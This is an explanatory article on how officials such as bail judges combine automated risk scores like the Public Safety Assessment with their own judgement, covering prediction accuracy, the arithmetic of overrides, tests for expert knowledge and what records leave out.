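# Human judgement alongside automated scores in decisions about people

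## What a score about a person is and how it enters a decision

A score about a person is a number or grade that a system computes from recorded facts, usually to predict something the person may do, such as miss a court date, default on a loan or commit another offence. Courts, welfare offices, lenders, employers and universities use such scores. When a decision matters a lot to the person, the institution often leaves it to an official who reads the score alongside other material. The official has *discretion*, the authority to choose among the permitted decisions, and a decision that differs from the system's recommendation is an *override*. This raises the questions of how a score can inform the official's judgement without replacing it, and when that judgement improves the decision.

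### From recorded facts to a decision

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether an arrested person goes home while the case is pending, and on what conditions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes such hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. Staff in the clerk's office searched online records and computed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring system that dozens of American jurisdictions use. The PSA assigns points based on nine facts: the person's age and eight items about the current charge and past record. *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which helps courts adopt the tool, gives the full points tables, so anyone can calculate a score by hand.

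Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old for theft. This person has another charge pending and one earlier misdemeanour conviction, missed one court date last year, and has never served a jail sentence. For the risk of missing court, the pending charge adds 1 point, the conviction 1 and the missed date 2. The total is 4 points, which converts to a score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. For the risk of a new arrest, age adds 2 points, the pending charge 3, the conviction 1 and the missed date 1. The total is 7 points, which converts to a score of 5 out of 6. A 23-year-old with the same record would have 5 points and a score of 4. For the risk of a new violent arrest, the total is 2 points, below the 4 at which the PSA adds a "violence flag".

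The flag is a *classification*, a category made by dividing scores at a *threshold*, the point at which the recommended treatment changes. A local grid combines the other two scores into a risk level. In the City of New Orleans' grid, people who score 4 for missing court range from level 2 to level 5, depending on their score for a new arrest. A violence flag moves a defendant up one level, and the level determines the recommendation on release and supervision.

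In Dane County, the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the history behind them. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The defence lawyer sometimes described the person's job, family and years in the area, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest. The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

The PSA score is calculated from past data, but local policy determines how it becomes a recommendation, and that policy changes. *Responsible Use of the PSA*, guidance from the same initiative, asks courts to drop the early grids, which matched scores and charges to a recommended decision. The newer grids apply only after a judge has decided on release. They should contain no recommendation to detain, no money bail and no automatic increase for serious charges. The guidance also advises against colouring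 high-score cells orange or red, because those colours can alarm judges needlessly. These revisions do not change how the PSA computes a score, but they could change the recommendation for the same 21-year-old.

### How well a score predicts

A small invented example helps with the terms. A court releases 100 people, whom a tool has sorted into three groups.

| Group | Predicted chance of missing court | People | Missed court | Came to court |
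|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Medium | 20% | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| High | 45% | 20 | 9 | 11 |

If the court reads "high" as a prediction that the person will miss court, it gets 11 *false positives*, people who came despite the prediction, and 11 *false negatives*, people who missed court but were not predicted to. If it also reads "medium" that way, false positives rise to 35 and false negatives fall to 5. The share of correct predictions is a poor guide here, because the first threshold gives 78 correct predictions, while predicting that everyone would come to court would give 80.

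*Calibration* is the match between predicted chances and what happens. The invented tool is perfectly calibrated, since 10%, 20% and 45% of the three groups missed court, as predicted. The other common measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"). *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. A coin toss gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the example, 20 people missed court and 80 came, which makes 1,600 possible pairs of someone who missed court and someone who came. The person who missed court is in the higher-scoring group in 891 pairs, and the two share a group in 468. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is 1,125 divided by 1,600, or 0.70.

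A tool can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it gave all 100 people a 20% risk, its predictions would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling people apart. Doubling every predicted chance in the table would leave the AUC at 0.70 but make the stated risks badly wrong.

Real tools have AUCs close to the one in the example. *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, by Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial instruments. Fazel and colleagues found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 for tools that courts use at sentencing, in independent studies with more than 500 people. *Risk assessment at the policing stage* (Burghart, 2025) reports a pooled AUC of 0.67 across 29 studies of tools for police.

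The pretrial review describes these similar numbers as "good to excellent" validity, while the sentencing and policing reviews describe them as "poor to moderate" performance. The difference is partly one of convention. The R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes* reports that the field commonly labels values from 0.64 to 0.70 good and anything higher excellent. Fazel and colleagues declined to use such labels, because researchers draw the lines in different places and the right line depends on the use. They also marked the evidence down because only two of their 36 studies reported calibration, both for a tool called Static-99. In one of those studies, the tool predicted nearly twice as many reoffenders as the researchers then counted.

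Raw rates make it easier to see what an AUC in this range means for defendants. In *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) checked the PSA against 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico. The share of people who came to court fell from 90% at the lowest score to 48.5% at the highest, and the share with no new offence fell from 92% to about 60%. So the scores rank people by risk, but about half of those with the highest score for missing court still came. These rates cover only people whom judges released, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem.

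A risk category's name doesn't show how likely the outcome is. The federal pretrial tool in the United States sorts people into levels 1 to 5. The Appeal's explainer *Risk Assessment* reports that fewer than 20% of people at level 5, the highest, go on to face a new charge during release, but a judge might suppose that level 5 means an 80% to 100% chance of trouble.

### Why a prediction does not settle the decision

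The court might impose a burden, such as weekly reporting to an officer, on everyone above the threshold. In the table, extending the burden from the high group to the medium group would reach 6 more people who would have missed court and 24 more who would have come anyway. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed hearing is compared with weeks of pointless reporting. The burden is worth imposing when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, where *p* is the chance that a person will miss court, *L* is the loss that the burden averts when it works, and *C* is its harm to someone who never needed it. Equivalently, *p* must exceed *C*/(*C* + *L*). For the medium group, *p* is 0.2, so a missed hearing has to be more than four times as bad as a needless burden to justify the extension.

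Attendance records can supply *p* but not *C* or *L*, which is why Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical. They explain some of the disagreement between strict and lenient judges the same way. The strict judge mainly wants to avoid releasing people who offend and the lenient one to avoid jailing people who would not, so the two can agree about a defendant's risk and still decide differently. Judgements about the tools also depend on how these errors are weighed. Imai and colleagues concluded from the early Dane County data that the PSA's recommendations might be needlessly severe unless a county puts a high enough cost on new crime and missed hearings.

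That inequality assumed that the burden works. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *Triage Score*. A risk score predicts what will happen without intervention by the court, but a judge also needs to know what will happen with it. They divide defendants into four types by their outcomes with and without cash bail. "Safe" defendants would not be arrested again in either case. "Preventable" defendants would be arrested again only if released without cash bail, "backlash" defendants only if the judge imposed it, and "hopeless" defendants in both cases.

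People with high scores include both those whom bail would bring to court and those who would miss court even with bail. People with low scores include those who would appear either way and those who would miss court only if bail were imposed. In the invented example, 9 of the 20 people in the high group missed court, so the score is 45% whether or not bail would have helped. Imposing bail on the group achieves a lot if it would have brought all nine to court, but burdens 20 people for nothing if it would have brought none of them.

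No one can sort individual defendants into the four types with certainty, since each person receives only one of the two decisions. Imai and colleagues offer a way to evaluate decisions on average, assuming researchers have the information the judges used, but they have not built a working triage score. The distinction still matters in practice, because a high score for missing court may be a better reason to send someone a text message than to detain them. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, reminders by letter, phone or text can improve court attendance by roughly 30% to 50%, while adequately designed studies do not show that bail money paid up front improves it. In two studies, supervising people with low scores either made no difference or was associated with more failures.

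### Recorded facts, unrecorded information and noise

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use a notation for what goes into the tool's prediction and the judge's. *Y* is the outcome, such as a missed hearing. *X* is the recorded facts, here the nine PSA items. *U* is *unrecorded information*, facts about the case that the judge can observe and the tool cannot, such as the defence lawyer's account of a new job. The Greek letter ε is *noise*, the influence of things irrelevant to the case, such as the judge's fatigue. The tool's prediction is *f*(*X*) and the judge's is *g*(*X*, *U*, ε), where *f* and *g* are the ways each turns inputs into a prediction.

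The judge's forecast can be better than the tool's because of *U*, or worse because of ε. The judge may also weigh *X* itself less consistently than a formula does, which is one reason formulas have done so well in a long line of comparisons with experts. In practice, *U* and ε are hard to tell apart. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give remorse as an example of *U* and demeanour as an example of ε, but a judge mostly reads remorse from demeanour. A cue is information if it helps to predict the outcome and noise if it doesn't, however important it seems to the judge.

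The notation separates three questions that arguments about these tools tend to run together:

- Does the tool predict? This compares *f*(*X*) with *Y*, and AUC and calibration belong here.
- Does it predict better than people do? This compares the tool's forecasts with the judge's.
- Do people decide better with it? This compares a judge's decisions with the tool against decisions without it.

A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next. A tool may predict fairly well but no better than judges. It may also predict better than judges but change nothing because they disregard it. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to discount a system's output after seeing it err, even when it is the better predictor, and would lose the benefit of a good tool. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow the output when available evidence shows it is wrong, which would leave the judge's *U* unused.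 A court hopes for *complementarity*, in which person and system together do better than either alone. From the evidence so far, which is mostly American, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give a qualified yes to the first question, find mixed results on the second, and see at most modest effects on the third.

The third question also involves more than forecasting. A sentencing judge may care about deterrence or what the offence deserves, so a decision that looks like a bad forecast may have been based on those concerns instead.

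### Four roles for a score

How much the official's judgement can add depends on the job that the institution gives the score.

A score can itself be the decision, as when software rejects every applicant below a cut-off. Nobody is then in a position to notice that the form has missed something important. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes an automated assessment for state-funded home care in which the assessor recorded no foot problems because the person was an amputee.

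A less binding arrangement makes the score a default that the official can override. The conditions in the PSA's release grids are "presumptive", meaning they apply unless the judge has a reason to set different ones. For example, the guide to these grids describes a person with no criminal record who faces a first-degree violent charge. That person will score very low, but the charge would give the judge a reason to depart from the grid. The guide also warns courts to limit exceptions, since too many would undermine the rule and bring back inconsistency.

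The score can also be one input among several, with no special weight in the decision. Severson and colleagues recommend this use for New Mexico, where judges would weigh the PSA together with circumstances it does not capture. The Dane County printout was somewhere between an input and a default, because it included a recommendation as well as scores.

A score can also help decide which cases get close attention. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, say that pretrial tools should inform decisions by helping a court identify the large group of lower-risk defendants and the small group of higher-risk ones. Judges usually have only a few minutes for each case, so time saved on the first group could go to the second. The risk is that nobody looks closely at the low-scoring cases, in which case the score has in effect decided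 them.

A score's official role can differ from its actual one in the other cases too. A default that no judge ever overrides works as a verdict, even if it is only a default under the court's rules. A judge with three minutes to read a thick file may have little chance to treat the score as anything but a verdict.

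## How much a reviewer must know to improve on a score

An official who overrides a score is claiming to judge that case better than the formula. Psychologists have tested claims like this for about a century, and experts have seldom judged better than formulas. Sometimes an expert knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out, but this helps less the more often the expert wrongly believes they have found such a fact.

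### Experts against formulas

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the research to a 1928 study of parole in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 offenders, such as age and type of offence, and counted how many were favourable. Prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts, and Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports results for two of them. Of the men these two expected to succeed on parole, 85% and 80% did, compared with 86% for Burgess's count. Of the men they expected to fail, 30% and 51% did, compared with 51% for the count. The count was about as good as the better psychiatrist on each kind of forecast. It also gave a forecast for every man, whereas the psychiatrists left many cases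 undecided.

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 comparisons between "clinical" predictions, which experts reached informally, and "statistical" predictions, which came from a fixed rule based on past frequencies. The rule did at least as well in essentially all of them, often with less information. In a 1943 study, for example, college counsellors predicted students' first-year grades from test results, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview. A formula that used only an aptitude score and school grades did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

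Meehl criticized how experts combine information, but he did not object to using their observations. A 1941 scale for predicting the results of electroshock therapy added up 30 ratings, many of them psychiatrists' own impressions of the patient. The scale was right for 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who did not improve, while the psychiatrists' overall forecasts were right for 52% and 49%.

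The formulas didn't need precise weights, either. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that "improper" linear models, which add up relevant facts without finding the best weight for each, predict surprisingly well. To see why, suppose the best formula gives one fact twice the weight of another, and the two facts are uncorrelated and on the same scale. Its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with scores that weight the facts equally, so both formulas rank people in nearly the same order. This is also why a tool like the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) can use small whole numbers as weights. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, its designers apparently estimated the weights statistically and then rounded them.

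Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, had the same result. Grove and four colleagues found 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole and business failure. The formula was clearly better in 64, the expert was clearly better in 8, and the other 64 were close to a tie. Grove and his colleagues counted a difference as clear if it was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. Their training and experience made little difference, and the eight studies that favoured experts had no subject or profession in common. A 2006 meta-analysis by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues covered 48 comparisons. Recht reports that 52% favoured statistical methods, 10% favoured experts and 38% showed similar performance.

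Many institutions kept their older procedures anyway. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes parole decisions in Pennsylvania, where a recommendation from prison staff went to a case analyst and then to an interviewer.

Because experts and formulas so often nearly tied, this record is stronger evidence that formulas are cheap and reliable than that they are far more accurate. It also comes from studies that compared experts with formulas, while an official may see the score before deciding. Laboratory experiments on algorithmic advice examine that situation directly.

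### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to relying on formulas. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the professor has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. Researchers leave such facts out of formulas because each one is rare, but the many kinds of rare fact may together affect a fair number of people.

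Grove and Meehl accept the example but doubt that many overrides resemble it. Anyone can see a cast, and everyone knows that a broken leg keeps people at home. When a parole board member sets a score aside because a prisoner seems to have changed, the board member can't easily tell whether the change is real, and nobody knows how well such impressions predict reoffending.

Grove and Meehl also argue more generally that experts' departures from formulas tend to be mistakes. When an expert and a formula make the same yes-or-no prediction, both are right or both are wrong, so any difference between their records comes from the cases where they disagree. If the experts had been right in most of those cases, they would have had the better record overall, and they usually didn't. For the many studies where experts and formulas tied, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that the departures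 did about as much good as harm.

Experts may still judge real broken-leg cases well. Most of their disagreements with a formula may arise because they weigh the same facts differently, or inconsistently from one case to the next, and the harm from those disagreements could outweigh the benefit of a few excellent ones. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement. They advised allowing overrides but setting a high bar for them.

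Experts make too many exceptions to a score, partly because they remember the exceptions that proved right better than the ones that proved wrong. Some institutions make this worse. For example, a judge who jails a defendant against a tool's recommendation never finds out whether that person would have come to court, so the judge can't tell whether the override was a mistake.

### The arithmetic of overrides

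Suppose a tool makes the right yes-or-no recommendation in 700 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer overrides 100 of its recommendations at random. The reviewer corrects about 30 wrong recommendations and spoils about 70 right ones, so accuracy falls from 70% to about 66%. In general, if a share *w* of *n* overridden recommendations were wrong, the number of correct decisions changes by *n*(2*w* − 1). Accuracy improves only if *w* is more than half, so the reviewer has to pick out cases in which the tool is wrong more often than it is right.

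Suppose 20 of the 1,000 cases contain a "broken leg", meaning a decisive fact that makes the tool's recommendation wrong. The reviewer spots 18 of them but also mistakenly sees one in 98 of the other 980 cases. The tool is wrong in two-sevenths of those 980 cases, so overriding it on the 98 false alarms corrects 28 decisions and makes 70 correct ones wrong.

| Overrides | Corrected | Spoiled | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
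|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| 100 at random | 30 | 70 | 660 |
| 18 real broken legs and 98 false alarms | 46 | 70 | 676 |
| 18 real broken legs and 42 false alarms | 30 | 30 | 700 |
| 18 real broken legs and 14 false alarms | 22 | 10 | 712 |

This reviewer catches nine in ten of the real exceptions and still makes the decisions worse. To break even, the reviewer could raise false alarms in no more than about 4% of the ordinary cases. The example also supports a warning from Grove and Meehl. If the institution persuaded the reviewer to drop the 18 good overrides but keep the 98 bad ones, the total would fall to 658.

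The bar of one half assumes that all errors are equally bad. Let *G* be the loss avoided by correcting a wrong recommendation, and *H* the loss caused by overriding a right one. By the same reasoning as for a threshold, overrides help when *w* is greater than *H*/(*G* + *H*).

In a court where a missed hearing is four times as bad as a needless reporting requirement, a judge who adds the requirement against the tool's recommendation has *G* = 4 and *H* = 1, so these overrides help if more than 20% of the people would otherwise have missed court. A judge who removes the requirement has *G* = 1 and *H* = 4, so these overrides help only if more than 80% of the people would have come anyway. In both cases, the dividing line is a 20% chance of missing court.

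Overrides can therefore lower accuracy and still do good. Suppose the judge in this court adds the requirement for 100 people, of whom 30 would have missed court, and it works for all 30. The judge has overridden 70 correct recommendations and 30 wrong ones, but has prevented a loss of 120 and caused a loss of only 70. The judge needs no special insight into anyone's case to do this. If people for whom the tool recommends no requirement have a 30% chance of missing court, the tool's threshold is too high for a court with these priorities, and lowering it would achieve much the same thing. To show that judges add knowledge of their own, a study has to compare their overrides with a well-chosen threshold as well as with the one in use.

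Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that judges often override these tools and that there is little evidence on when overriding helps, although some economists have measured this from court records.

### Conditions for doing better together

Whether a reviewer and a score can do better together than either alone depends first on what information the reviewer has. Recht considers a reviewer who knows only the recorded facts. The Brier score, a common penalty for forecasts, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for a missed hearing and 0 for attendance. If 20% of a group with identical recorded facts miss court, and everyone in the group gets the same forecast *p*, the average penalty is 0.2(1 − *p*)² + 0.8*p*², which is lowest when *p* is 0.2, the group's actual rate. Under other penalties, too, the best forecast depends only on the group's rate.

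Recht concludes that statistical rules beat intuition "almost by definition" once people agree to judge forecasts by their average success. That is true of an ideal rule that uses the correct rates, but a real formula has to estimate them from past cases, and Recht notes that it can go out of date within a few years as the population changes. The long record of comparisons is therefore better evidence for actual formulas than the proof is.

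The proof also assumes that the reviewer has no additional information. Suppose instead that the reviewer learns from the defence lawyer which people in the group have steady work. Half of them do, and 10% of those miss court, compared with 30% of the rest. A reviewer who forecasts 10% and 30% has an average penalty of 0.15, compared with 0.16 for a forecast of 20% for everyone. Inconsistency can easily cancel this small gain. If the reviewer's forecasts scatter at random around 10% and 30%, the variance of the scatter adds to the average penalty. A standard deviation of 10 percentage points adds 0.01, which equals the gain.

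To improve on a score, a reviewer with relevant unrecorded information must add more signal than noise. The reviewer must also be able to tell which cases the information bears on, since a lawyer's remark about a job may help a lot in assessing one defendant and not at all in assessing another whose job is about to end.

Even then, better forecasts may not change any decisions. Suppose a reviewer can split a group with a 20% risk into two halves with risks of 10% and 30%. If the court requires reporting only above a 50% risk, every decision stays the same. If the threshold is 25%, the decision changes for half the group. Reviewers are most likely to be useful when the risk is close to the threshold, or when they know something as decisive as a broken leg.

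### Testing for knowledge that the score lacks

An expert can be less accurate than a formula and still have information that would improve it. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test of whether experts' decisions still help to predict the outcome among people whose recorded facts are the same. The hypothesis under test is *Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*, which means that the expert's prediction *Ŷ* adds no information about the outcome *Y* once the recorded facts *X* are known.

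The test pairs cases whose recorded facts are identical or nearly identical. A computer decides at random, with even odds, whether to swap the expert's two predictions in each pair. It then counts the errors across all pairs and repeats the process many times. If the expert's predictions reflect only the recorded facts and some noise, they should do about as well as the shuffled ones. If they have fewer errors than nearly all the shuffled versions, the expert was probably using other information.

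Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whether to admit them. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard tool, computes a risk from nine facts such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. About 42% of patients met at least one of these criteria.

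| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors did poorly if judged only on accuracy, but they were evidently trying to avoid sending home patients who needed admission, and the most accurate cut-off would have sent home 27% of those patients. The cut-off of 1 is a fairer comparison because it missed nearly as few of them as the doctors did, and it admitted fewer people unnecessarily.

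Even so, the doctors had information that the score lacked. Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine facts. In most pairs, swapping the decisions would not have changed the number of errors, because the doctors treated both patients alike or the patients had the same outcome. In the other 44, the doctors admitted the right patient and discharged the right one 42 times, and got them the wrong way round twice. Without extra information the split should have been about even, and none of 1,000 random shuffles of the decisions within pairs did as well as the real ones. The doctors' extra information may have included the patients' medicines. Blood thinners, for example, make severe bleeding more likely, and the score doesn't include them.

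The result is strong evidence that the doctors knew something useful, but it doesn't show how much better decisions could become. It also leaves open whether a tool with more inputs could capture the same knowledge. Adding a question about blood thinners to the formula, for example, might remove some of the doctors' advantage. Admission might also have affected the outcome by making an urgent procedure more likely, in which case the result would overstate how much the doctors knew. A different specialist usually decided on the procedure, so this is less of a concern.

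Judges would be harder to test this way because of selective labels. The hospitals mostly avoided this problem by checking whether discharged patients came back.

### Predicting what a decision would change

So far a recommendation has counted as right if its forecast came true, which ignores what the decision would change. *Triage Score*, by Imai and colleagues, calls defendants "preventable" if police would rearrest them only without bail, and "backlash" if police would rearrest them only with bail. Everyone else has the same outcome either way, so bail lowers a group's rearrest rate by the share of preventable defendants minus the share of backlash defendants.

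Suppose bail would lower one group's rearrest rate from 45% to 42%, and another's from 20% to 5%. A risk score ranks the first group as higher risk, although bail lowers the second group's rate by five times as much. A judge who releases the first group without bail and sets bail for the second contradicts the score, but might be right. The judge may also know something unrecorded about how bail would affect a particular defendant. For example, a defendant who missed a hearing because they had no way to get there needs transport more than bail.

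Clinicians used to raise a similar objection to formulas, saying that they wanted to change behaviour, not just predict it. Grove and Meehl replied that anyone who chooses a treatment is predicting that it will make a good outcome more likely, and that this prediction needs evidence too. That seems right, but the evidence is hard to get for both formulas and people because each defendant receives only one decision, and a judge's experience is a poor guide to the effects of bail.

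Imai and colleagues tested their framework on a trial in four Utah counties, where judges received the PSA for a random half of defendants. Without it, judges required cash bail in 52.7% of cases despite a PSA recommendation of release without bail. The researchers compared decisions with and without the PSA under many assumptions about the harm of bail, the harm of a rearrest, and how much to regret bail that turned out to be unnecessary, and which decisions were better depended on those assumptions. Decisions with the PSA tended to look better as the assumed harm of bail rose, because the PSA made judges less harsh. In some cases the ranking also depended on whether the analysis accounted for what would have happened under the other decision.

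The method assumes that researchers have the information the judges used. This was plausible in Utah, where judges made these decisions from paper files without a hearing and the researchers obtained the files. It would be much less plausible for a judge who had just spoken to the defendant. The method therefore works worst for the reviewers who have the most unrecorded information to contribute.

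### When a language model can read the file

Some of what a reviewer knows beyond a nine-item score is already written down in police reports and caseworkers' notes. Grove and Meehl pointed out in 1996 that researchers can code anything in a document for use in a formula, for instance by counting the words for aggression in a young offender's file. Language models make this far easier, and Recht observes that they have widened the range of data a statistical rule can use. Studies disagree about whether machine learning beats older formulas on the short lists of facts in current risk tools, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that its gains tend to be largest with complex data such as text, which is a reason to expect better predictions from these documents.

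In Utah, judges had the charges, an officer's sworn account of a paragraph or two, the results of any online search of the person's record and sometimes the PSA. The PSA does not use the officer's account, but a language model could read it along with everything else, which would leave the judge with almost no private information. At Dane County's live hearings, by contrast, a defence lawyer could mention something that was not in any file, and the judge could ask about it. Interviews and home visits offer the same opportunity. If a model could read the whole file, a reviewer's advantage would lie mainly in finding out things that nobody has written down.

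Imai and colleagues used a language model, Llama 3, to convert the Utah officers' accounts into numbers so that they could adjust for what the judges had read. They did not compare the model's predictions with those of the judges or the PSA.

Researchers could adapt the expertise test to make that comparison. They would check whether experts' decisions help predict outcomes beyond what the score's inputs predict, and then repeat the check with the written file added to the inputs. If the experts' advantage disappeared in the second check, it had come from the file. Pairing cases would not work there, because no two narratives are identical. For complicated data, Alur and colleagues suggest checking instead whether a model predicts new cases better when it has the experts' decisions as an extra input.

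Language models may also be able to spot broken legs. An ordinary formula needs past cases of people in hip casts before it can take a cast into account, whereas a language model can use the general knowledge that people in casts tend to stay at home. But a model can also flag a decisive fact where there is none, and its false alarms would spoil good recommendations, as a person's do. When clinicians told Meehl that a case was different, he wanted to know how often they had been right when they said so, and a court could likewise record how often a model is right when it flags an exception.

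## What a score represents and what it leaves out

Formulas and language models both work from a description of a person that somebody else has written. This description, or *representation*, records the person in categories and features that an institution has chosen. A reviewer who knows how the institution made the description has a better idea of where to look for missing facts that would change the prediction.

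### How a person becomes a record

An institution first chooses the categories. The PSA, for example, has a category for missed court dates but none for the reasons people miss them. Staff then fit the person into the categories, which takes some interpretation. Suppose a defendant went to the wrong courthouse and reached the right one an hour late. A clerk has to enter this as a missed date or not, and the entry won't show that the case was borderline. Finally, the system computes a score from the entries.

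*Representation Fidelity* (Elstner and Potthast, 2026) writes the first two steps as a function α that turns a person *v* into a record *x* = α(*v*), and the last as a function *c* that turns the record into a decision, *c*(*x*). If two people *v* and *w* have the same record, then *c*(α(*v*)) = *c*(α(*w*)) for any *c*, so a better formula cannot distinguish between them. To do that, the institution has to change the record or somebody has to consider information outside it.

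Their main example is a bank that asks loan applicants how long they have been in their current job. People who have just changed jobs score badly on this question, even if they have worked steadily for 20 years. Elstner and Potthast consider the question unjustified for this group even if it predicts well for everyone else. They give no repayment figures for job changers, so the figures here are invented to show how the problem could arise. Suppose 100 applicants have been in their jobs for less than a year and are otherwise alike on paper. Sixty came from another steady job, and 3 of them will default. The other 40 have never held a job for long, and 8 of them will default. The bank gives all 100 a risk of 11%, which is perfectly calibrated for the 100 together, but the real risk is 5% for the steady workers and 20% for the others. If the bank rejects everyone above 10%, it turns away 57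 steady workers who would have repaid.

Changing jobs is common, so the bank could solve this by adding a question about the previous job. But it can't add a question for every circumstance that affects one applicant in a thousand. Cen (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception in Data-Driven Decision-Making*, points out that even tools that perform almost perfectly on average can do badly for specific people. *Outliers Exist* adds that those people often suffer the consequences through no fault of their own.

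Sometimes a record has the right category, but the category is too coarse. Elstner and Potthast mention the form that determines who receives a care allowance in Germany. It rates people's independence in activities such as moving around and washing on a four-point scale. One applicant might need a little help every day, while another might need none for most of the month and be unable to get out of bed for the rest. An assessor could easily give both the same middling grade, although they need very different kinds of help.

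### Registration, reckoning and judgement

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's theory of intelligence centres on *registration*, which means making sense of the world by taking it to consist of certain objects with certain properties. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell explains in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (2026) that he saw objects and properties as results of registration, whereas earlier AI researchers had taken them as given. Keer (2022), in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, quotes his comparison with a group of islands. The number of islands depends on how small an outcrop one is willing to count, and there may be no definite answer. Similarly, the number of missed court dates on a defendant's record depends on the clerk's practice as well as on what the defendant did.

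Smith uses *reckoning* to mean manipulating representations, however skilfully, without being able to check them against the things they represent. *Judgement* includes that check, and in the abstract of a talk, *Reckoning and Judgment*, he defines it as "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" that suits the situation. Someone with judgement knows that a description can be wrong, cares whether it is, and *defers* to the world when the two conflict.

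Smith gives the example of a computer that has to copy a file to the USB stick in its drive. If someone swaps the stick first, the computer copies the file to the wrong one, because it cannot distinguish the stick the user meant from whatever stick is in the drive. A risk score has a similar limitation, because it applies to whoever fits the record. If a clerk pulls up the record of someone else with the same name, the formula still produces a score. A judge who reads that a 21-year-old has a burglary conviction from 19 years ago should check whose record it is, since the person would have been about two at the time.

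On this account, someone reading a score has to check the description as well as the prediction. Before asking whether a 45% risk is too high to release a defendant without conditions, the judge should ask whether the defendant really failed to appear on the dates in the record. An explanation of how the system reached its score doesn't replace this check. According to Hauser's review of Smith's 2019 book, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Smith had doubts about "explainable AI", methods for showing how a system arrived at its output. Such an explanation has to reduce a detailed model to a few coarse terms, and Smith thought this reduction was the source of the harm. The PSA's points table, for example, fully explains every score, but it has no entry for a defendant who missed a hearing by going to the wrong courthouse.

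Even a language model given the whole file has only what the caseworker noticed and thought worth writing down. Mitchell makes a similar point about language models in general, which learn about a world that people have already put into words.

Smith predicted in 2019 that no approach to AI then in use or under discussion would lead to genuine intelligence. Mitchell still agrees, and thinks that language models have no self that could have anything at stake. Schrier (2021), in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, notes that Smith did not rule out artificial judgement in principle. This dispute matters less for reviewing scores than it may seem, because a current language model would probably notice the error in a record that shows a burglary conviction at age two. An institution therefore no longer needs a person for every check of this kind. Smith could still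 say that the model doesn't care about the mistake, but the defendant mainly needs somebody or something to catch it. Schrier also argues that only someone with a stake in the outcome can be accountable for a decision. This is a different reason to keep a person in charge, and like arguments from dignity it doesn't depend on accuracy.

### Objections to Smith's account

Keer found it hard to tell which parts of Smith's account describe a definite mechanism and which are placeholders for a theory nobody has worked out yet. The USB example is fairly specific, but Smith also likened judgement to *phronesis* (practical wisdom) and said it involves prudence and even virtue. The specific part is enough for many purposes. A court would struggle to test its staff for virtue, but it could plant errors in practice files and count how many they catch.

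Smith's advice was always to include human judgement when using reckoning systems. This is harder to defend, because an institution can put a person in charge of a decision without getting judgement in his sense. A tired judge who copies out the recommendation is also only reckoning. Judges who do depart from the recommendation may make things worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found this for 90% of the judges in the bail decisions it studied. Hauser also points out that racism and sexism were in people long before they were in algorithms, and asks what this means for Smith's advice.

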